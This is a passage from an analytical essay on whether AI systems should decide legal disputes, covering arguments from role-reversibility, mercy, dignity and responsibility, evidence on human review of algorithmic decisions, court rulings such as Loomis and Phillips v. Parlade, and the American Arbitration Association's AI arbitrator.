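Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why people invented them. The possibility of changing places also makes jurors careful, because each can think "there but for the grace of God". A perfect machine wouldn't need that warning, but the argument about equality would still apply, because however accurate the machine was, it wouldn't be the nurse's fellow citizen.

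Many human judges also have little or no chance of being in the position of the people they judge. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction, and a 60-year-old will never again be a juvenile defendant. Deportation is the hardest example for role-reversibility to explain, since a judge who was born a citizen normally can't be deported. A defender of role-reversibility can say that the judge might have been born somewhere else. But if imagining the exchange is enough, people can also imagine an AI as the defendant, and if only a real risk counts, deportation hearings before such judges already fail the test.

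Role-reversibility also serves as a safeguard, since rulers who live under their own laws have a reason not to make cruel ones and can't easily exempt their friends. A machine may have no wealth to protect and no friends, so it might not need this safeguard that human judges need. But the officials who choose its settings and the company that owns it do have interests, so a democracy could at least insist that the machine's rulings bind them like everyone else.

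Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't rule out machine judges forever. They suggest, for "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", that the law will be ready for them when it has robot defendants.

### Can a program show mercy?

In a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. They draw on a tradition that includes Aristotle and Seneca.

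Aristotle's equity differs from Seneca's mercy. Equity corrects a general rule in a case the lawmaker didn't foresee, such as that of a claimant who appealed a day late because she was in hospital. Mercy is leniency from someone who could justly punish more. The court applies equity if it gives the nurse six months because the legislature never had addicts in mind, and shows mercy if it agrees that she deserves 12 months but gives her six anyway.

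A machine could in principle learn equity, since lawyers can argue about what a law was meant to achieve. Mercy seems harder. Call the facts of a case x, the deserved sentence d(x) and the merciful reduction m(x). The final sentence is

s(x) = d(x) − m(x).

Once a program contains m, everyone with the same facts gets the same reduction and can complain if they don't. The reduced sentence s is then the one the rules prescribe, so the nurse has received what she was entitled to rather than mercy. Reducing sentences at random wouldn't be mercy either, because she would only have been lucky.

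This reasoning may apply to human judges too. A judge who shows mercy for good reasons should treat similar people alike. If she does, she also follows some m, even if nobody has written it down. If she doesn't, then of two similar nurses, the one who weeps convincingly may get six months and the one who freezes may get 12. Sympathy also swayed the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment.

Even if mercy requires a human, that human doesn't have to be the judge. A machine could find the facts and set the 12-month sentence, while a panel of citizens had the power to shorten sentences, much as presidents can pardon people. The panel wouldn't need the power to convict anyone or lengthen a sentence in order to show mercy.

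### Dignity, and judges who don't care

Human rights lawyers usually start from dignity. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. According to Farooqui, Zou and Lefley argued in 2025 that a fair hearing must respect the defendant's dignity, which includes being heard by someone capable of human judgment and empathy. On this reading, Article 6 already contains a right to a human judge, although its drafters in 1950 had no reason to write one down. The European Court of Human Rights hasn't yet had a case about an AI judge.

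On this view, a machine handles the nurse as a file, while a judge who looks at her sees someone with a life to lose. But judges don't see everyone equally well. Cary Coglianese cites a 2011 study of disability claims at one US Social Security office, where some of the 15 busiest judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Differences in empathy may explain only part of that gap, but a claimant assigned to one of the strict judges gains little from the judge being human.

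Coglianese would therefore prefer a right to human empathy to a right to a human decision. The machine would decide, and officials with less paperwork would have time to listen, explain and help. This suits disability benefits well, because claimants often need help as much as a ruling. It suits the nurse's case less well, because the official who listened to her would have no power to shorten her sentence.

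States and companies also make many decisions without feeling anything. A parliament that raises the pension age doesn't consider one exhausted bricklayer, and an insurer rejects his claim under standard terms. People may call both decisions harsh, but few would say that an organisation's lack of emotion violated his dignity. A defender of human judges can fairly reply that the people inside an organisation can feel shame and change their minds, but that is an argument for the importance of responsibility rather than warmth.

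### Who may condemn

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from mere penalties such as parking tickets, because people who punish someone also express blame. On this view, the court that imprisons the nurse declares that she did wrong. But blame has to come from someone, who should be subject to the same moral demands and open to blame in return. Today's machines don't seem to meet that condition, so they could imprison the nurse without being able to condemn her.

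This argument allows machines to decide parking fines and undisputed debts, but it also applies outside the criminal courts. When Michigan used its MiDAS software to determine that people had committed fraud, it accused them of dishonesty as well as demanding money. The Dutch tax authority did the same when it labelled parents guilty of malice or gross negligence.

Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, applies a broader version even to construction disputes, where often nobody has done anything shameful. He argues that the state may force the losing party to pay only if a human has made the judgment their own and can answer for it, and if courts can supervise the process. Wisdom and empathy are welcome but not required. English law even lets the parties agree that an arbitrator need not give reasons, but they can't agree to do without a responsible human author.

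Judges and arbitrators generally can't be sued for bad decisions, so Meliniotis has to separate responsibility from liability. An arbitrator who signs an award accepts that others may criticise the reasoning and hold it against them. Meliniotis also considers the objection that humans often disguise their real reasons. He replies that a human judge can fail to live up to the ideals of judging, while an AI has no relation to those ideals.

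It isn't clear how much this gives the loser. Officials took part in the Dutch decisions, and parents still waited years for the government to take responsibility. A state could instead accept responsibility as an institution, by compensating people for the machine's errors and making a minister answer to parliament for adopting it. Meliniotis calls such responsibility a legal fiction, but the law uses it constantly. A builder can get his money back through it, which he can't do through the signature of an arbitrator who is immune from liability. The nurse has a better complaint, because she can ask who actually thinks she did wrong.

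In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas distinguishes explaining a decision from being answerable for it, since a machine might explain its ruling perfectly while nobody answers for it. He counts answerability and reciprocity among the values of a good legal process, but doesn't rule out AI properly replacing judges in some settings. His view is therefore compatible with requiring a human judge for the nurse but not for a passenger claiming compensation for a delayed flight.

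An AI might also one day be a moral subject, with interests of its own and an understanding of right and wrong. It could then perhaps blame people and deserve blame, in which case the argument from condemnation would no longer exclude it. There is no agreed test for whether an AI is a moral subject. Punishing such an AI would also be difficult. If one of a thousand identical copies took a bribe, imprisoning that copy would mean little to the rest. People might also wrong the AI by making it a judge without asking it.

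### Flipping the coin

Eric Posner's wish for a human to "flip the coin" in close cases is easier to understand as a point about responsibility. When the legal reasons are evenly balanced, someone still has to choose, and Posner wants it to be a person whose choice others can dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's summary of his lecture, he also points out that judges belong to a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure. If one judge sides with a landlord, the tenants can campaign, and another judge can rule the other way.

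Letting a machine decide evenly balanced cases also brings back the problem of correlated errors. If 1,000 such disputes between landlords and tenants each go to a different, unbiased judge, landlords will win about 500. A model that very slightly favours landlords, and always picks the side it favours, will rule for them in all 1,000. Meliniotis similarly notes that human biases vary from judge to judge, while a single system would repeat its own bias everywhere.

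Engineers could fix this by having the software choose at random whenever the arguments are balanced. Tenants would win about half of those cases, and the method would be more impartial than any judge. Anyone who still objected would have to value a human's choice for its own sake. Many people wouldn't object, since they already accept lotteries for school places.

### The reasons official bodies give

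In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, considers access to a human judge part of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The UN Human Rights Committee regards the right to such a tribunal as absolute. Satterthwaite states her conclusion as her own view and doesn't derive it from the wording of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

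She does report reasons from the judges she consulted. Some said that family cases and other sensitive matters need human understanding, or that only a human finding of guilt respects a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that AI can't reason, and so can't give a reasoned decision. This last reason would not apply to the perfect machine, because it concerns what machines can do, but the appeal to dignity still would.

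Satterthwaite also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which in 2025 based the legitimacy of justice on "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". But that belief is a matter of public acceptance, and it could change as people get used to machines.

Her standard covers small claims as well as serious crimes. She argues that people with small claims may depend heavily on the money and shouldn't have to give up human adjudication. The automated rulings on small debts that Latvia's parliament approved in May 2026 might still meet her standard, because a debtor can object. Meliniotis describes an English online procedure in which an algorithm sets the instalments for a debtor who admits a debt and asks for time to pay. That procedure might also meet the standard, because either party can ask a judge to reconsider. A Special Rapporteur's reports carry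 weight in legal argument but don't bind states.

UNESCO scheduled its guidelines for courts to launch on 4 December 2025. They contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). The main reason for guidelines in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) is practical. In a 2023 survey of people who work in justice systems, 44% already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. The UN Innovation Network's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* describes the aim as strengthening "human-led justice", which assumes that humans should lead.

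India's Supreme Court went further in draft regulations released on 3 June 2026. Under regulation 4, AI must remain "strictly subservient" to human judgment, and regulation 20 forbids any judicial outcome reached by an algorithm alone. Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms* (2026) calls the prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable". They cover risk scores for bail and reoffending, although Wisconsin's highest court allowed a similar score in *Loomis*. The draft also contains a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and encourages courts to use AI for tasks such as translation and legal research.

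The court acted after a series of AI mistakes. In one case from February 2025, a tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew an order that cited nonexistent precedents (Mint, *What do the Supreme Court’s draft AI rules mean*, 2026). Better software could prevent such mistakes, so they don't justify an absolute ban. Regulation 8 comes closer to the argument from responsibility, because it stops officials from excusing a wrong decision by blaming an opaque system or a hallucination.

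The Indian rules were still a draft in July 2026, and the court was accepting comments until the 15th. According to the Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026), they would take effect only on dates set by the Chief Justice of India and, for the courts below, by each High Court's chief justice.

### When every judge has a stake

The treaty to divide the stars shows a tension in role-reversibility. In an ordinary trial, a juror lives under the law of theft but has no stake in the theft being tried. Someone whose house the defendant had burgled couldn't serve on the jury. Courts can require both exposure to the law and distance from the case because the law covers many cases.

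The division of the stars is a single case, so no arbiter can both be neutral and have to live with the result. A judge from India gains if each person gets an equal share, and a judge from Tuvalu gains if each country does. An AI with no share is neutral, but it never has to live with the result. If the states gave it some stars so that it shared in the outcome, it would no longer be neutral. A human arbiter is therefore no better placed than an AI, though the two are compromised in different ways.

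Mercy and condemnation matter less here because the division punishes nobody. They would matter more if the AI later had to decide which states had broken the treaty and what those states should lose.

### Authors of their own future

Raz's point about choosing a spouse may also apply to a whole civilization, whose people may want to choose their own future even if someone else would choose better. An AI that decides who gets the stars also decides much about which religions, languages and forms of government will spread, and if its ruling lasts for billions of years, humans will live in a future they didn't choose.

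But humanity is many people with different plans. In a world vote, the girl in the Azerbaijani village would have one vote in 8 billion, and if her side lost, she would live under a rule she had rejected. She would have hardly more control than under the AI. If authorship meant personal control, nobody in a group this large could have it.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a better account of what the vote gives her. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the principle that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each tends to favour the answer that suits them and the people they understand best. So a society must treat people as equals in a way they can all see, not just according to a theory that may be correct. An equal say in the decision meets this requirement, because even those who think the result is wrong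 can see that they had it.

Even if the AI divided the stars equally, the girl could not tell this from a division that favoured its developers. With an equal vote, she could at least see that nobody's opinion counted for more than hers.

A supporter of the AI can answer that it leaves every human equally without a say, and that people can easily see this. Christiano would probably reply that equality is supposed to advance people's interests, and taking the decision away from everyone sets those interests back. The AI's developers also wouldn't be in the same position as everyone else, since they chose how to train it.

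Before a vote can be held, someone must decide whether each country or each person gets a vote, which is the same disagreement the AI was supposed to settle. Christiano's theory concerns the equality of persons, so it supports counting people, but a small country that feared for its survival might not accept that.

Authorship doesn't entitle a majority to leave the girl with nothing, since that would be writing her future for her. And if the alternative were a war over the stars, most people would reasonably accept a fair ruling they hadn't written. They could keep much of the authorship by choosing the principle themselves and letting the AI work out the shares.

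### Is "human" the right boundary?

The division would also bind beings who aren't human. Settlers might bring livestock or wild animals to other planets. Some of the settlers might be digital minds, if such minds turn out to be conscious. Most of the humans it would bind wouldn't have been born yet.

Role-reversibility gives odd results for AIs and animals. A human who decides whether an AI should be deleted will never face deletion, so if the AI has interests, it can make the nurse's complaint in reverse. Another AI might be closer to its equal. Humans and animals can't exchange places at all, since a pig can't judge a human in court and a human judge will never be a pig on a farm. Animals would need guardians to argue for them, and a guardian's species matters less than how well it understands the animals and whether someone can replace it.

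Giving digital minds equal votes would also be difficult. If 8 billion humans shared the decision with 72 billion digital minds, humans would have 10% of the votes. The makers of digital minds could create a majority by copying them. People could avoid this by giving digital minds protection without votes, but rulers have often proposed the same for humans they didn't want to count as equals.

The case for keeping human judges is strongest when a decision affects future people, because people alive today resemble them in body, needs and mortality more closely than any current AI does. But the interests of present and future people can differ. Someone alive now may want to claim the stars quickly, while people born in 500 years would want some left. Those future people can't vote, and no human arbiter alive today will have to face them.

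## Does a human in the loop control the decision?

A human in the loop often has some control, because judges and officials reject a machine's advice more often than critics expect. But rejecting advice doesn't reliably make decisions more accurate. If the machine is usually right, a reviewer has to be very good at spotting its mistakes to avoid adding more errors than she removes.

Keeping a person in the loop seems to avoid the choice between a human judge and a machine. The person is supposed to catch the machine's errors, use discretion when a rule fits a case badly, and take responsibility for the result. Someone can do one of these jobs without the others. A clerk may catch every wrong figure in a benefits file but have no power to soften a harsh rule, and a judge may take responsibility for a ruling she has hardly read.

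Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input, as EU regulators do. Green concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and software companies avoid blame by pointing to the human reviewer. Some evidence published since he last revised the paper in 2022 is more favorable to human reviewers.

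### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims, each with a yes or a no, and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer checks every decision and overturns half of the 500 wrong ones, which corrects 250. She also overturns 5% of the 9,500 right ones, which introduces 475 new errors. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92.75%, even though she is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

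Call the program's accuracy p, the share of wrong decisions she overturns w, and the share of right decisions she overturns r. Accuracy after her review is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w.

This is an improvement only if

w / r > p / (1 − p).

The table shows the ratio w / r she needs for different programs, and what the same reviewer would do to each.

| Program's accuracy | Ratio needed | Accuracy after her review |
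|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.08 | 53.2% |
| 80% | 4 | 86% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.55% |

The first row roughly matches Michigan's MiDAS when it made fraud findings without human review. Even a reviewer who decided each finding by coin toss would have greatly improved the results. Human approval is therefore most useful when the software is bad. The reviewer in the table stops helping once a program is right about 91% of the time, and an agency that keeps improving its software may not notice when the software passes that point.

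However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose she reviews only refusals, 95% of which are right, and that wrongly refusing food to a family like Bismillah Bee's is ten times as bad as wrongly giving it to another. The ratio she needs then falls from 19 to 1.9. Her actual ratio is 10, so she does more good than harm.

How much a human reviewer helps also depends on which cases reach her. Suppose 500 of 10,000 refusals are wrong, and half of the wrongly refused people object but only 2% of the rightly refused do. She would then see 250 wrong decisions and 190 right ones, and could correct more decisions than she spoiled even by tossing a coin. This favours reviewing cases when someone objects, as Latvia does with its automated debt rulings, over having an official sign every case. But people have to know that they can object, and in Michigan many didn't find out in time.

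### What reviewers do in experiments

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

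Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised how often they chose to use it from 66% to 73%. It also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points, yet people who could adjust the predictions were more confident in what they submitted.

The participants weren't rubber-stamping the model's estimates, since they changed 63% of them. But they changed the least accurate ones slightly less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. One likely reason is that the model's largest errors were for students whose results didn't match their profiles. The participants saw only the profiles, so they couldn't have known that a particular student had done surprisingly well. An official who can phone an employer or visit a family has a better chance of catching such errors.

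Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania used a tool that estimated the risk to a child, but they also had the advantage of hearing the caller and being able to look at the family's records. For a time, a fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

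The evidence on officials is mixed in other ways too. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In one of them, members of the public were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A reviewer who did the same could approve an algorithm's prejudiced mistakes and reject its fair decisions. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this bias, but they were tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when they had good reason to be alert to it.

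*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. It suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. But it also found that people who trust machines less blindly are not necessarily better at accepting good advice. Cadets answering a survey experiment may behave differently from officers in a war.

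When people see the AI's advice also seems to matter. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments worse, particularly if they saw it before forming their own opinion. This supports Wu and Lin's proposal that judges should form an opinion before they see the software's recommendation.

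### Judges and risk scores

American judges have used risk scores in real cases for years, which gives researchers better evidence than studies of volunteers. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this evidence, including the first randomized trial in a working court. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about an arrested person to estimate risks such as missing a court date. Judges saw the assessment in only some of the cases.

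When judges saw the tool's recommendation, they followed it 70% of the time. But seeing it made no detectable difference to how often their decisions were too harsh or too lenient, measured by whether people reoffended. A comparison found the tool's recommendations harsher than judges' unaided decisions, because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. Judges who ignored the tool may therefore have spared some people an unnecessary payment or a stay in jail.

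Judges in Virginia could also ignore a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, but black defendants received longer ones. Judges used their discretion to show something like mercy, but prejudice probably influenced their sentences too.

Some judges use discretion much better than others. A study of 62 judges found that a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or other aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address did little to predict how someone would behave if released. Either kind of judge would satisfy a law that requires only that a human decide.

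Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. This is good evidence that judges don't always follow the tool, but weaker evidence that oversight works, since the judges in the trial kept control of their decisions without getting measurably better results.

This evidence also reveals little about how judges would treat the output of language models. Most of the risk tools in use are simple formulas that give a judge a number or a category. A language model can write a full judgment with pages of reasons, and a judge who would ignore a score of 8 out of 10 may find it harder to reject a well-written argument. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded tools that draft documents, and there is still little direct evidence on how judges review those drafts.

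Better models also make the reviewer's job harder. If the federal judges in the car-accident experiment had reviewed GPT-5's answers, which were all correct, every change they made would have counted as a mistake. Their review might have been useful on a legal problem where the model was weaker.

### How many American judges use AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). The judges used tools built for lawyers more than general chatbots.

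The low response rate makes the headline figure uncertain. The 69 judges who reported using AI are 62% of those who replied but only 14% of those the researchers asked. Judges who disliked the subject, or didn't want to reveal what they did, may have ignored the email. Only six appeal judges answered, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeal judges as a group.

Many of these judges have to set their own limits on AI use. Court administrators hadn't offered AI training to 45.5% of them, and another 15.7% weren't sure whether training had been offered. About a quarter had no official AI policy for their chambers, while a fifth banned its use. Chambers policies matter for human control because clerks do much of a federal judge's research and drafting, so a judge who never uses an AI tool may still sign an opinion that relies on one.

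Less is known about state courts, which handle far more cases. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reported that panelists at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. A four-hour morning would leave less than two and a half minutes for each case. Only 10% to 12% of San Diego judges responded to a survey, and several who had tried AI tools had stopped using them because they produced inaccurate information.

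### When a signature is enough

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep the judge in control of sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, and gave him six years in prison. The Supreme Court ruled that a score may not determine the sentence, and that a judge who considers one must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The judge in Loomis's case had named some, so the court upheld the sentence.

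This rule is hard to enforce. Suppose a judge is leaning towards probation, sees a high score and chooses prison instead. She can truthfully write that the defendant has a long criminal record and committed a serious offence, and both would support a prison sentence. The score changed the result, but nobody could tell from her reasons. Researchers can compare sentences across many cases with and without scores, but that doesn't help a particular defendant on appeal.

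In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada went further towards accepting nominal control in *Phillips v. Parlade*. A man sued the judge in his state court case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, but he argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the state judge had issued this one in a case before her.

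As Eugene Volokh explained in Reason, Navarro held that the man couldn't sue the state judge in federal court even if the judge had relied on AI. She didn't find that the judge had done so. The man could still have raised the allegation in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint.

In *Pintarich*, the Australian court required a mental process for something to count as a decision, whereas Navarro considered only what kind of act it was. Her approach makes sense for judicial immunity, which lets judges rule without fear of being sued by the loser. Immunity would give them little protection if every loser could demand proof that the judge had thought hard enough. But her approach also means that a machine's ruling can get the same protection as a judge's own if a judge signs it.

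Appeals and discipline may work better. According to Saxena, a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted. A San Diego judge on the Stanford panel read the case, *Campos v. Munoz*, as a warning that judges can face discipline for approving AI-generated work without checking it. But invented citations are unusually easy to prove. If every citation is real and the judge has simply followed the AI's output on which witness to believe, nobody outside her chambers is likely to find out.

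Some judges try to reassure people by disclosing how they use AI. In August 2026, Illinois judge Sarah Smith issued a standing order explaining that she uses AI for tasks such as summarizing and editing, but that her decisions are "never delegated to AI", according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. Lawyers can learn from the order which tasks to ask about, but they still have to trust her account of where summarizing ends and deciding begins.

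### Designing a better review

Defenders of human oversight can fairly blame most of these failures on bad design. Officials often check cases in a hurry, after seeing the machine's answer, and with no information beyond what the machine used. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, while having to answer to others reduced automation bias. Judges, who rule in public under their own names, may therefore be better overseers than anonymous clerks.

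One improvement is to get a genuinely independent second opinion. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time, and an official who decides the same cases without seeing its answers is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

of cases. A third person then studies only those. If she gets 85% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 97.4%, better than either the program or the official alone. The program is right in about 68% of the disagreements, so she has to do better than that to be worth her salary. The method is expensive, because an official still has to decide every case, and the benefit shrinks if the official and the program tend to make the same mistakes.

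An agency could spend less by having experts thoroughly re-examine a sample of a few hundred decisions a month, with time to call witnesses, instead of giving every file two minutes. These checks would have exposed Robodebt's averaging quickly. A person whose file wasn't in the sample would still need an appeal.

The agency could also test its reviewers by mixing files with known answers into their ordinary work, including some where the machine's decision is deliberately wrong. It could then estimate w and r and see whether review was helping. Reviewers who know that some files contain planted mistakes may also pay more attention. Reviewers who get in trouble for every disagreement will soon stop disagreeing, so the agency needs to judge them by whether their changes are right, not by how many they make.

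People could also reverse the roles and have a machine help a human check. Researchers worked with judges and staff of the Los Angeles Superior Court on *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so no opponent is there to point out a missing document or an inflated debt. Extra checking is therefore useful in these cases, whether a person or a machine does it.

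Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. This seems better than requiring a human in every case, which assumes that the oversight works. But an agency that wants the algorithm has an interest in finding that its own reviewers do well.

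A human in the loop can also help an agency win acceptance for a system that the human barely affects. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments were too small to improve the forecasts much. Together with Sele and Chugunova's results, this suggests that public acceptance is poor evidence that a human check works.

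### Approving what nobody can check

Suppose the treaty to divide the stars required a human council to approve the AI's division. If the capability gap is small, the council might find real mistakes. As the gap widens, the council becomes less able to tell a right division from a wrong one, until it is equally likely to reject either and w equals r in the formula. If the AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the council reverses 10% of the AI's answers regardless of merit, accuracy falls to 86%.

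Governments have already had a milder version of this problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American agencies became more expert as they dealt with railways, statistics and complex science, which made their decisions harder for courts and Congress to follow. Overseers increasingly checked procedure, such as whether an agency had kept a proper record and given reasons, instead of the substance of its decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the Supreme Court's deliberations over an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

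Checking an AI's procedure has some value, but it would not show whether the AI's division was fair. The council could confirm that the AI had interviewed the girl in the Azerbaijani village and that nobody had altered its instructions. Procedure can also become a burden. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of an air quality standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

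Caputo hopes that AI will let overseers examine the substance again, by translating technical material and identifying the assumptions behind a decision. Advisers from competing developers could do this for the council. He also proposes that an agency should have to go through a new procedure when it significantly changes its model. If the treaty adopted this rule, the council's approval of one version of the AI wouldn't cover a significantly changed version.

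The council could also refuse the proposal, which would leave the stars undivided and let the states try again. Suppose a wrong permanent division would be 100 times as bad as the delay from rejecting a right one. If the proposal has a 5% chance of being wrong, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, while refusing it has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. With these numbers, the council should refuse without reading the proposal, and the states should keep testing the AI. If delay would let one state seize the stars first, refusing would do more harm and the answer could change.

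People can still consent to a decision whose content they can't check. A patient can't tell whether the surgeon will cut in the right place, but she can decide whether she wants the operation. The people of Tuvalu could likewise decide whether to accept equal shares for each person, even if they couldn't check the calculations. But unless they understood the principle and could refuse without ending up with nothing, their approval wouldn't show that they had agreed to be bound. Even then, it wouldn't be evidence that the AI had worked out the shares correctly.

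## Who may hand a decision to an AI, and can they take it back?

People can authorize a machine to decide a whole class of cases without looking at each one, and for ordinary disputes that can be enough to make its rulings legitimate. A parliament can do this by statute, the two sides of a dispute can do it by agreement, and a government can do it by delegating to an expert body. These arrangements are acceptable largely because somebody can refuse the machine's authority or later withdraw it, which the treaty to divide the stars does not allow.

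Human judges already get their power through a general authorization, since voters don't approve each eviction or divorce. Latvia's parliament likewise made a single decision covering future cases when it approved automated rulings on small debts.

But Latvia's legislators could read the rules the program would follow. If they let a language model decide contested debts, they could only test it and hope that it would handle new cases as well as the test cases. That is true of a human judge too, but a software update can replace the model overnight.

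### By statute

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a tribunal must be "established by law" as well as impartial. A court can fail the first requirement even if its judges are fair. In 2017 Iceland's justice minister replaced four of an expert committee's top 15 candidates for a new appeal court with four others. Parliament approved her list in a single vote. One of the four she added later helped decide the appeal of Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson, who had been convicted of driving offences. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that he had not had a tribunal established by law, though it did not find that the judge was biased.

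An AI judge would therefore need at least a law on who picks the model, how it is tested and who may change it. If a ministry or a supplier quietly installed a new version, a defendant could make much the same complaint as Ástráðsson. The Court also expects states to choose judges for their technical competence and moral integrity. Tests could measure some of a program's competence, but it isn't obvious what would count as integrity. Some countries might also have to amend their constitutions. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", a phrase that would be hard to read as including software.

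A legislature can avoid most of these problems by letting a machine decide first and a court afterwards. Under the Court's case law, a body that isn't a proper tribunal may make the initial decision if a court can then reconsider the facts and the law. Article 22 of the GDPR also lets a statute authorize automated decisions. The legitimacy of the machine's rulings then depends on court review, which is of little use to people who can't afford to go to court or, as in Michigan, don't find out in time that they can appeal.

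### By agreement

In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private person decide their dispute, and courts enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025 (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It is the closest working example of people consenting to a machine's ruling. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards.

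Suppose a roofer claims that a building firm owes her $12,000. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), her case would go roughly like this:

1. She files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the rules. The firm has ten business days to agree too. If it refuses, she gets her money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.
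2. Both sides send in arguments and documents, with no hearing. The AI summarizes what they sent, and they can correct the summaries.
3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Either side can object, for example because of bias, and the AAA then replaces the arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the main issues, takes the arbitrator's comments and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is then final, and the arbitrator can correct only slips such as a wrong calculation.

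The two sides can also agree at the start that the award will be advisory.

Because a human signs the award, this is an AI-assisted decision, and the AI isn't yet an arbiter. But the American Arbitration Association describes the human's part in two ways. It promises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page *AI Arbitrator*, while under its rules both sides consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The roofer would find it hard to learn which description fitted her case. She never sees the AI's draft, so she can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it, and she has agreed not to call the arbitrator to testify in court.

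So far the tool takes only construction disputes between two parties who rely entirely on documents. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) said in *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) that it expected to expand the tool later that year, but in late October its website still listed only those cases. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

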